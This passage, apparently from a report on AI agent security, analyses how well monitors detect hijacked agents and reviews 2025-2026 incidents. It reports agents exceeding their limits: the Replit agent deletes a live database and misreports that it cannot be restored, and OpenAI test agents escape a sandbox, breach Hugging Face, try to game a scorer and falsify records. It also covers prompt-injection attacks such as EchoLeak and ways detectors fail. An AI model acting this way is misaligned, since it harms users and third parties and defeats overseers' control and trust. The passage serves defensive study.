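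After an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted and on whose behalf. If several agents share one account, even a complete record of their actions may not show which agent made a payment or who had instructed it. *Delegation Without Trust* would require cryptographic evidence at every handover between agents, tracing the authority back to the human who granted it.

Even a perfect record of identities can mislead investigators. Kanchi describes "attribution laundering", in which an insider changes only the list of actions that an agent sees. The agent then does the damage with its own valid permissions, and the log attributes the action to the agent. Investigators could trace the damage to the insider only if the company had also logged what the agent was shown and who had edited the list.

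## How well monitors detect hijacked agents

A monitor may have all the information it needs to tell whether a session was hijacked and still misjudge it. Researchers have measured how often this happens on thousands of recorded sessions. Attacks were common in most of these tests, but hijacked sessions are probably rare in a company's daily work. A monitor that looks good when attacks are common can look poor when they are rare.

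### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a monitor reviews finished sessions, and the testers know which ones attackers hijacked. As before, recall is the share of hijacked sessions that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Recall means little without precision or the false-positive rate, because a useless monitor that flags every session has a recall of 100%.

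Most monitors score each session and flag those that reach a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hijacks but also flags more harmless sessions. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

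An AUROC of 0.9 means that, 90% of the time, a monitor gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't mean that nine alerts in ten are correct, because that also depends on how common hijacked sessions are. If a security team receives 50 harmless sessions for every hijacked one, most of its alerts could be false alarms.

### Two sources of test sessions

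AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, simulates four workspaces in which an agent handles email and files, plans travel, manages a bank account, or works in the messaging service Slack. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) lists 97 tasks and 629 planted attacks in the benchmark. The attacks are instructions that testers put in something the agent will read while doing its task. In the banking workspace, for example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to someone else.

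After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's tool calls, its final answer and the state of the workspace. It labels an attack successful if, for example, the money reached the attacker's account, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's conduct. The code also identifies failed attacks, in which the agent read the planted instructions but didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

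AgentDrift, a newer benchmark, contains 12,536 artificial traces generated by one language model. They cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. The harmless traces include 1,500 deliberately confusing ones, called hard negatives.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let *π* be the attack rate, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, *Nπ* are hijacked, and the monitor flags *Nπr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *π*) sessions are harmless, and it flags *N*(1 − *π*)*f* of those. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so *N* cancels out:

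precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The ratio of correct alerts to false ones is easier to work with:

correct : false = [*π* / (1 − *π*)] × (*r* / *f*).

If half of all sessions are hijacked, most of a monitor's alerts will be correct as long as its recall is higher than its false-positive rate. If only 2% are hijacked, there are 49 normal sessions for every hijacked one, so recall must be more than 49 times the false-positive rate for most alerts to be correct.

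A monitor with a recall of 80% would need a false-positive rate below 1.63% to meet that condition. With a recall of 100%, it would still need a rate below 2.04%. Better recall can't make up for a high false-positive rate, because recall can't exceed 100%. In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

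Axelsson illustrates the problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, the one sick person almost certainly tests positive, but so do about 100 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

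### Detection at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or abnormal behaviour in agents' traces. In the test sets that also contained normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied this share to test how the detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed relevant work, but it shows that attacks are usually far more common in these tests than a security team should expect in practice.

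They then built several detectors and tested them on AgentDrift. The one described earlier, which combines tool counts with general features of the trace, had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold in advance to flag 80% of the hijacked training traces. On new traces, it flagged 77.1% of those that were hijacked and 19.2% of those that weren't.

At an attack rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked. The detector catches about 15 of them. It also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, so its precision is 7.6%. An analyst who opened all 203 alerts would find about 12 false ones for every correct one. On a test set that was half attacks, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 80%.

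The other detectors have the same problem to different degrees. In this table, "behaviour" means only the general features, without tool names. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare an agent's actions with the user's request, and its two versions use different models.

| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Hijacks caught, of 20 | False alerts, of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
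| Behaviour | 0.830 | 16 | 278 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |

The detector that analyses the order of the calls does best here because its false-positive rate is 4.5%, although it catches the fewest hijacks. Even so, about three in four of its alerts would be false.

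Precision also depends on the harmless sessions used in the test. The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the deliberately confusing ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were confusing. A vendor could therefore triple a product's advertised precision by testing it on easier harmless sessions.

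Nobody knows the true attack rate for most organisations, and it may be well below 2%. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if it were one session in 1,000, this detector's precision would fall to 0.4%. An analyst would then open about 250 alerts to find one hijack.

### New tasks and new tools

A detector can also score well by recognising tasks from its training data rather than detecting attacks. Researchers usually split their traces at random into training and test sets, so sessions in which agents did the same task may end up in both.

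In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much randomly dividing sessions between training and test data inflates the scores of a detector that Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. The data covered 80 tasks, with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One version of the detector read only the tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of each result. Its AUROC was 0.898 with random division but 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test data. The AUROC of a version that read the text of the arguments and results fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

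Zavrak also found that some attacks are much harder to detect than others. In one test, the detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments and the results of tool calls, but only 37% of those that changed the arguments alone. The second figure is rough because it is based on just 57 attacks. The finding still matters for the accounts-payable agent, because Tuesday's fraudulent payment looks much like an honest one apart from the account number.

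On AgentDrift, new tasks made little difference to the detectors of Abbasi and colleagues, probably because all the tasks in one field of work use the same tools. New tools did matter. Besides raising false alarms, as described earlier, hiding the tool names at test time made some detectors worse at ranking the traces:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tools new |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 |
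| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Behaviour and order of calls, with some names hidden in training | 0.943 | 0.794 |

Of the first three detectors, the one that read the order of the tool calls performed best with familiar tools but worst with unfamiliar ones. The rankings changed when about half of the calls involved new tools. This detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, so if a company replaced all of its agent's tools, the monitor could flag most harmless sessions.

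Hiding some names during training, the remedy mentioned earlier, didn't worsen detection when the tools were familiar. The reversal between the detectors with and without tool counts may also be less common in practice than on AgentDrift, where no two fields of work share a tool. It didn't appear consistently when Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs.

### Transfer to a second benchmark

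A company that buys a trained detector will use it on agents the detector's makers have never seen. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by training detectors on AgentDrift and testing them on recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. They used 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 runs without an attack.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The one that combined behaviour with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so its alerts did not help distinguish them. Detectors of the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks. The designs could therefore work on AgentDojo, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift did not help them do so.

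The reason may be how the benchmarks were built. A detector that read all the text in each trace had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, but it could rely on clues such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training traces and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed phrases used in the attacks appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. Searching for those phrases would give an AUROC of 0.998 without analysing the agent's behaviour. Near-perfect results on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise a hijacked agent.

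AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark and transferred well to AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't read tool results, so it can't have relied on the attack phrases in them. Comparing actions with the user's request may be a more general method than learning patterns from examples. These scores could overstate its performance, though, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo when developing it.

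A monitor could rank runs well and still raise mostly false alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacked, about one alert in ten would be correct (precision 0.096). With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rule flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs but only 3.8% of harmless ones. At the same attack rate, about one alert in three would be correct (precision 0.320). The sample of harmless runs was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Sonnet precision extends from 0.203 to 0.591.

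On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck flagged a larger share of harmless traces with the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (31.3%), than with Llama (22.1%). One possible reason is that a Llama 3.3 70B model generated the AgentDrift traces, so they may have resembled the Llama judge's own output. Another is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A company would have to test the monitor on its own sessions to find out whether a newer model reduces false alarms.

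### Microsoft's test with an intent profile

Copty and colleagues tested whether a monitor detects hijacks better when it has an intent profile, their structured statement of what an agent is for. They ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent to produce 10,536 traces. The attack succeeded in 2,480 traces and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 had no attack. The monitors, which also used GPT-4o, had to separate the successful attacks from the other traces.

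A monitor that received only the trace and the user's request had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the agent's raw configuration raised it to 0.897. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.909. The highest AUROC, 0.949, came from giving the monitor the intent profile instead of the raw configuration.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, the profile-based monitor's precision was 75.9%, compared with 95.9% for AlignmentCheck. Their recall was similar, at 93.3% and 91.2%. These results don't conflict with the AUROCs, because one monitor may generally give higher scores than another, so the same threshold can be lenient for one and strict for the other. Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor also had better recall at most low false-positive rates, which suggests that a higher threshold would have suited it.

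Both precisions come from a test in which nearly a quarter of the traces were hijacked, but the published counts can be used to recompute them for a lower attack rate. The profile-based monitor caught about 2,314 hijacked traces, which were 75.9% of its alerts, so it must have raised about 735 false alerts on the 8,056 traces that were not hijacked, a false-positive rate of 9.1%. The same calculation for AlignmentCheck gives about 97 false alerts, or 1.2%. With these rates and *π* = 0.02, the formula gives a precision of about 17% for the profile-based monitor and 61% for AlignmentCheck. The paper does not report these two precisions, which are calculated from its results.

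| Monitor, tested on AgentDojo | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with GPT-4o | 91.2% | 1.2% | 61% |
| Intent profile with GPT-4o | 93.3% | 9.1% | 17% |

The GPT-4o rows come from Copty and colleagues, and the other two from Abbasi and colleagues. AlignmentCheck's precision varies from 9.6% to 61% on the same benchmark, and several differences between the studies could contribute. The studies used different language models as judges, and the choice of model greatly changed the result even within one study. Abbasi and colleagues kept AlignmentCheck's original rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong, so each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm. Copty and colleagues changed AlignmentCheck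 to give a score between 0 and 1. They also say that all their monitors received the tool results, which AlignmentCheck normally excludes.

The studies also counted different sessions as harmless. Abbasi and colleagues used runs without an attack, whereas almost 99% of the non-hijacked traces in Microsoft's test were failed attacks. This difference alone probably doesn't explain Microsoft's better result, because AlignmentCheck flagged failed attacks slightly more often than attack-free runs in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues.

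The recomputed precisions are unreliable as forecasts because a real company's harmless sessions would mostly be ordinary work, and Microsoft's test had only 97 ordinary sessions. AlignmentCheck raised about 97 false alerts in total, so it could have flagged none of those sessions or, in principle, all of them. A company might also welcome many of the "false" alerts in this test, since it would want to know that someone had sent its agent a malicious email, even if the agent ignored it.

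GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and one version of it also produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used. Newer agents may resist planted instructions much better. That would be good for the company, but the lower attack rate would reduce the precision of any monitor whose recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. Hijacks that succeed against newer agents might also be subtler than those in the test.

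Attackers can also influence some of the signals that detectors rely on, so recall against a determined attacker may be lower than in these tests. Only one of the eleven audited evaluations included attackers who adapt to the detector. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and also found that such tests were rare, and that tools for monitoring agents as they run lacked empirical validation.

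### Figures from real use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In "auto mode", a language model acts as the monitor and decides instead, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees.

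The same test included 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, such as deleting something it judged to be in the way. The monitor missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

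These rates are for single actions, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for whole sessions in the benchmark studies. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 50 checked calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. Precision can also be low when dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the same false-positive rate and a recall of 83% would give a precision of about 17%, so about five in six blocks would be mistaken.

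A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compares the monitor with human approval. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were working on a test project, not their own, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that frequent approval prompts are a weak safeguard.

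Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A language model also judged how serious the harm was.

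The figures from real use tell us little about hijacking because they mainly cover agents overstepping on their own. The later post also reports a prompt injection test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the company's latest models. The agents' own resistance therefore accounts for nearly all of the result, so the test can't show how many hijacks the monitor would catch.

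All these numbers come from the company that sells the product. Neither post estimates how often attackers hijack agents in real use, which a security team would need to know to predict its own precision. Zavrak also defers tests on real attack logs until such logs become available.

### The value of an imperfect alert

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the AgentDojo runs, the agents had access to the tools they misused, so a check on which tools each agent may use would have allowed every hijack. AlignmentCheck flagged about nine in ten. Tighter permissions might have stopped some of these attacks, but for the rest, even an imprecise monitor is better than no detection.

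How much false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that, with conventional security software, acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, but ignoring alerts makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies for how long a company should wait before responding. For an agent, an alert could instead trigger a cheap automatic check, and a person would review only the sessions that fail it.

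Suppose the accounts-payable agent had the detector that raises 15 correct and 188 false alerts per 1,000 sessions. For each alert, software could hold the payment and compare its destination with the supplier's account on file. If this check cleared 95% of the harmless flagged sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones, about 14 hijacked and nine harmless sessions would remain, so around 60% of the cases that reached an employee would be real fraud. The 95% is invented, but it matters less than the source of the extra information. A second language model that read the same trace might repeat the first one's mistakes, whereas the supplier record is separate from the trace.

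Anthropic uses a similar sequence. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the model then reasons at length about only the flagged calls, which reduces the final rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also clears some correct alerts, so the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% after the fast filter to 17% after both stages.

A false block can also cause little disruption. When auto mode refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Gusto, which uses auto mode, reports at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which would be intolerable if every refusal ended the session. Similarly, after a refused payment, the accounts-payable agent might only need to check the purchase order again.

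Follow-up checks can't catch a hijack that the monitor didn't flag. In the invoice example, about five of the 20 hijacked sessions would raise no alert, and in those sessions only the agent's permissions would limit how much money the attacker could take.

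## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

A benchmark can measure how often a monitor flags a hijacked session, but not whether anyone acts on the alert. Real incidents provide some evidence of that. The important details in each of the six cases below are whether the credentials were valid, what the permissions allowed, who noticed the problem and how, and how long that took.

The cases can't show how often either kind of control works. Companies mostly disclose failures and seldom announce that a permission check refused a bad request or that a monitor stopped an intrusion early. Three of the six cases also involve agents that developers were testing. In two of those, the developers had switched off the usual safeguards and told the agents to break into computers, a much riskier task than an ordinary business agent has.

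### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to their customer records in Salesforce using OAuth tokens. In August 2025, attackers who had stolen these tokens from Drift's owner, Salesloft, used them to copy the records. Google's security researchers dated the first thefts to August 8 and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

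The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce's permission check accepted them when the thieves used them. Monitoring the chat agent's behaviour wouldn't have helped, because the agent took no part in the theft. A monitor at Salesforce might have detected large exports from unfamiliar addresses. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens on August 20, 12 days after the first thefts. They told Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, about the breach three days later.

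The identity company Okta reported a rare success against the attackers, who also tried a stolen token on its Salesforce records. Salesforce refused the connection because Okta's access rule required an approved network address as well as a token.

### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a way for an outsider to hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could read the email and send some of the user's private information to the outsider. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, not a real attack, and Microsoft said no customers were affected.

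Copilot would have been using valid credentials and reading only what its user was allowed to read. Those permissions suit an employee's assistant, but they are too broad for a program that may follow a stranger's instructions. The demonstration also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Aim Security reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft had fixed it by May. We can't infer from those dates how soon a customer would have noticed a real attack.

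The Replit case, in July 2025, involved no attacker. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his approval. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent had valid access to that database, and Lemkin's instruction was only text that the model could disregard. He discovered the loss himself, apparently within a day. The agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it. An agent's account of what it has done is therefore a poor substitute for an independent log.

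### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents exploited flaws in this server to get online and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

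#### Credentials and permissions

OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the package server. In May, some of them used it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the credential from new test runs in early July, but the agents found another way to post.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July activity at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Posting a message required only the permissions needed to install packages. A rule about which agent could install which package would therefore have allowed the agents to coordinate even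 if it had been applied correctly at every step.

Once online, an agent found valid credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to gradually obtain more powerful credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. In a notice first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

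#### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings before July 11. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

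On July 4, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert followed the next day, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 with a rebuilt server and tighter restrictions, and the agents were online again on July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June 27 alert was correct and came 14 days before the break-in, so a more accurate monitor would have helped only if staff had also responded differently to its alerts. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

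#### Detection and attribution

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitor, which uses a language model to help separate real threats from routine security signals. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the detection happened "earlier this week" and that the intrusion ran over a weekend. The monitor therefore probably caught the intrusion near its end or shortly afterwards. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

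The monitor could detect an attack without identifying who was behind it. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent system, but not which model it used or who was running it.

OpenAI's own discovery began at 12:03 UTC on July 19 with an alert about unusual identity-related activity on its package server. Responders started shutting down the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitor itself.

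At first, nothing connected this alert to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Both companies had been alerted by unusual behaviour, but they needed records of credentials and accounts to work out that they were investigating the same attack.

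#### Disagreement about the agents' goal

Investigators still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the attacker was trying to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, think the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

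The agents had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems for either purpose, so a monitor could have blocked them without settling the question.

Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records.

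### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine in Australia visited a government portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent began with routine access of the kind researchers use. When the portal refused it some information, the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it, and found a way around the refusal.

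Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

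The portal correctly refused the request, but the agent could bypass its access rules. This violates Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor. Adding behavioural monitoring would have been reasonable, because a refusal followed by a successful read of restricted files is a clear warning sign. But without access rules, the portal would have refused nothing, and reading an internal file might have looked like any other download.

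Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the Australian government's stopped the agent or raised an alarm that led to a prompt response. OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity that the Hugging Face incident had partly prompted. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. Five days later, the agency that runs Medicare's services reported the breach to the national cyber security centre. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems didn't detect the breach.

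### Claude models that reached real companies

The Hugging Face incident also led Anthropic to review its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open.

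The models didn't start with credentials for any of these organisations. In one incident, a model exploited weaknesses in a real company's systems, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems.

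A judge that compared these actions with the assigned task might have allowed them, because the task was to break into a computer. Attacking a simulated company and attacking a real one can involve the same tool calls, so the judge would have needed to know who owned the target. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look. A network rule that blocked everything outside the test would have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models believed.

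Monitoring the models' reasoning could have helped in some runs. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but continued. In another incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, considered that it might be on the real internet but persuaded itself that everything was simulated. A monitor reading its reasoning would have seen a warning, followed by a mistaken reason to dismiss it.

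PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour. Monitoring on the receiving end worked, but too late to protect the 15 systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### How long detection took

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the unauthorised activity to the event in the third column. The table omits EchoLeak because there was no real attack to detect. Where only a month is known, the delay is a range.

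| Case | Start | Detection or response | How it came about | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | August 8, 2025 | August 20: tokens revoked | action by Salesloft and Salesforce | 12 days |
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | user found the loss | user checked his own data | apparently within a day |
| Hugging Face, by the victim | July 11, 2026 | July 16: public disclosure | anomaly monitor | 5 days, with detection earlier |
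| Hugging Face, by OpenAI | July 11, 2026 | July 20: link to its own agents | security alert, then matching credentials | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August: known to OpenAI | review of past activity | 44–74 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | April 2026 | July 24: all three identified | review of stored transcripts | 85–114 days |

The two longest delays occurred in cases where nobody found the problem until a later review. Anthropic began its transcript review on July 23 and identified all three incidents the next day, so the evidence had been available for months. Real-time monitoring might have greatly shortened these delays, although the June 27 alert at OpenAI shows that an alert may not be enough.

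Telling the victims can take days or weeks more. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it learned of the access.

### Which controls failed and what changed

The next table separates controls that were missing or too loose from those that were present but ineffective. The Hugging Face case has two rows because the agents got past controls at both companies.

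| Case | Permissions and isolation | Monitoring | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | too loose: stolen tokens worked from any address at many customers | missing or ineffective until August 20 | Salesloft revoked the tokens and later took Drift offline |
| EchoLeak | too loose for a program that reads strangers' emails | present and ineffective | Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers |
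| Replit deletion | too loose: the agent could change live data | missing | Replit separated development data from live data and added a planning-only mode |
| OpenAI's test environment | present and ineffective: the package server gave agents a way out | present and ineffective: early alerts didn't end the tests | OpenAI removed the package server, tightened isolation and expanded monitoring |
| Hugging Face's systems | present and ineffective | present, but late | Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced credentials and sped up its alerts |
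| Medicare portal | present and ineffective | missing or ineffective | the government set up a taskforce and plans to move the data to a newer system |
| Anthropic's tests | missing: only the prompt ruled out internet access | missing in real time | Anthropic stopped the tests, then planned stricter checks of test environments and more continuous monitoring |

None of these organisations responded by replacing permissions with monitoring. OpenAI and Hugging Face strengthened both, and Anthropic plans to do so. OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", but that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. OpenAI now requires its high-risk tests to run inside isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions.

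OpenAI also aims to monitor the reasoning and actions of every model that is connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses the failure of June 27, when people knew about the activity and let the test continue. OpenAI is developing a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

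According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate reviewer used in its coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. These claims are plausible, but the companies are judging their own products after learning what the attacks looked like. They also don't give the false-positive rates for this detection.

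Those rates matter because such incidents are rare even among agents told to attack computers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. If a monitor had caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would have raised about 141 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 20 would have been correct. Under a rule like OpenAI's, staff would have had about 30 minutes to decide on each serious alert.

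## Checking each action against identity and task together

An alert leaves an agent with all its permissions until somebody responds. Some newer designs instead limit an agent to what its current task needs and check every tool call against that limit. Each call must also fall within the permissions that the company has given the agent's identity.

Tuesday's fraud passed the check because the accounts-payable agent's identity permits any payment of up to $10,000. Monday's task required only one payment of $6,200 to one account. It is hard to work out what a task requires (*T*) because the agent has to read an email to learn what to pay, and an attacker may have written that email. Progent, Conseca and CaMeL deal with this problem in different ways.

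### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It applies a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments. For the accounts-payable agent, the policy might be:

```
forbid pay_invoice when amount > 10000
allow  read_email  when folder == "invoices"
allow  find_order
allow  pay_invoice when account in accounts_on_file
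```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. It then sends the agent the reason for the block and repeats the user's request, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

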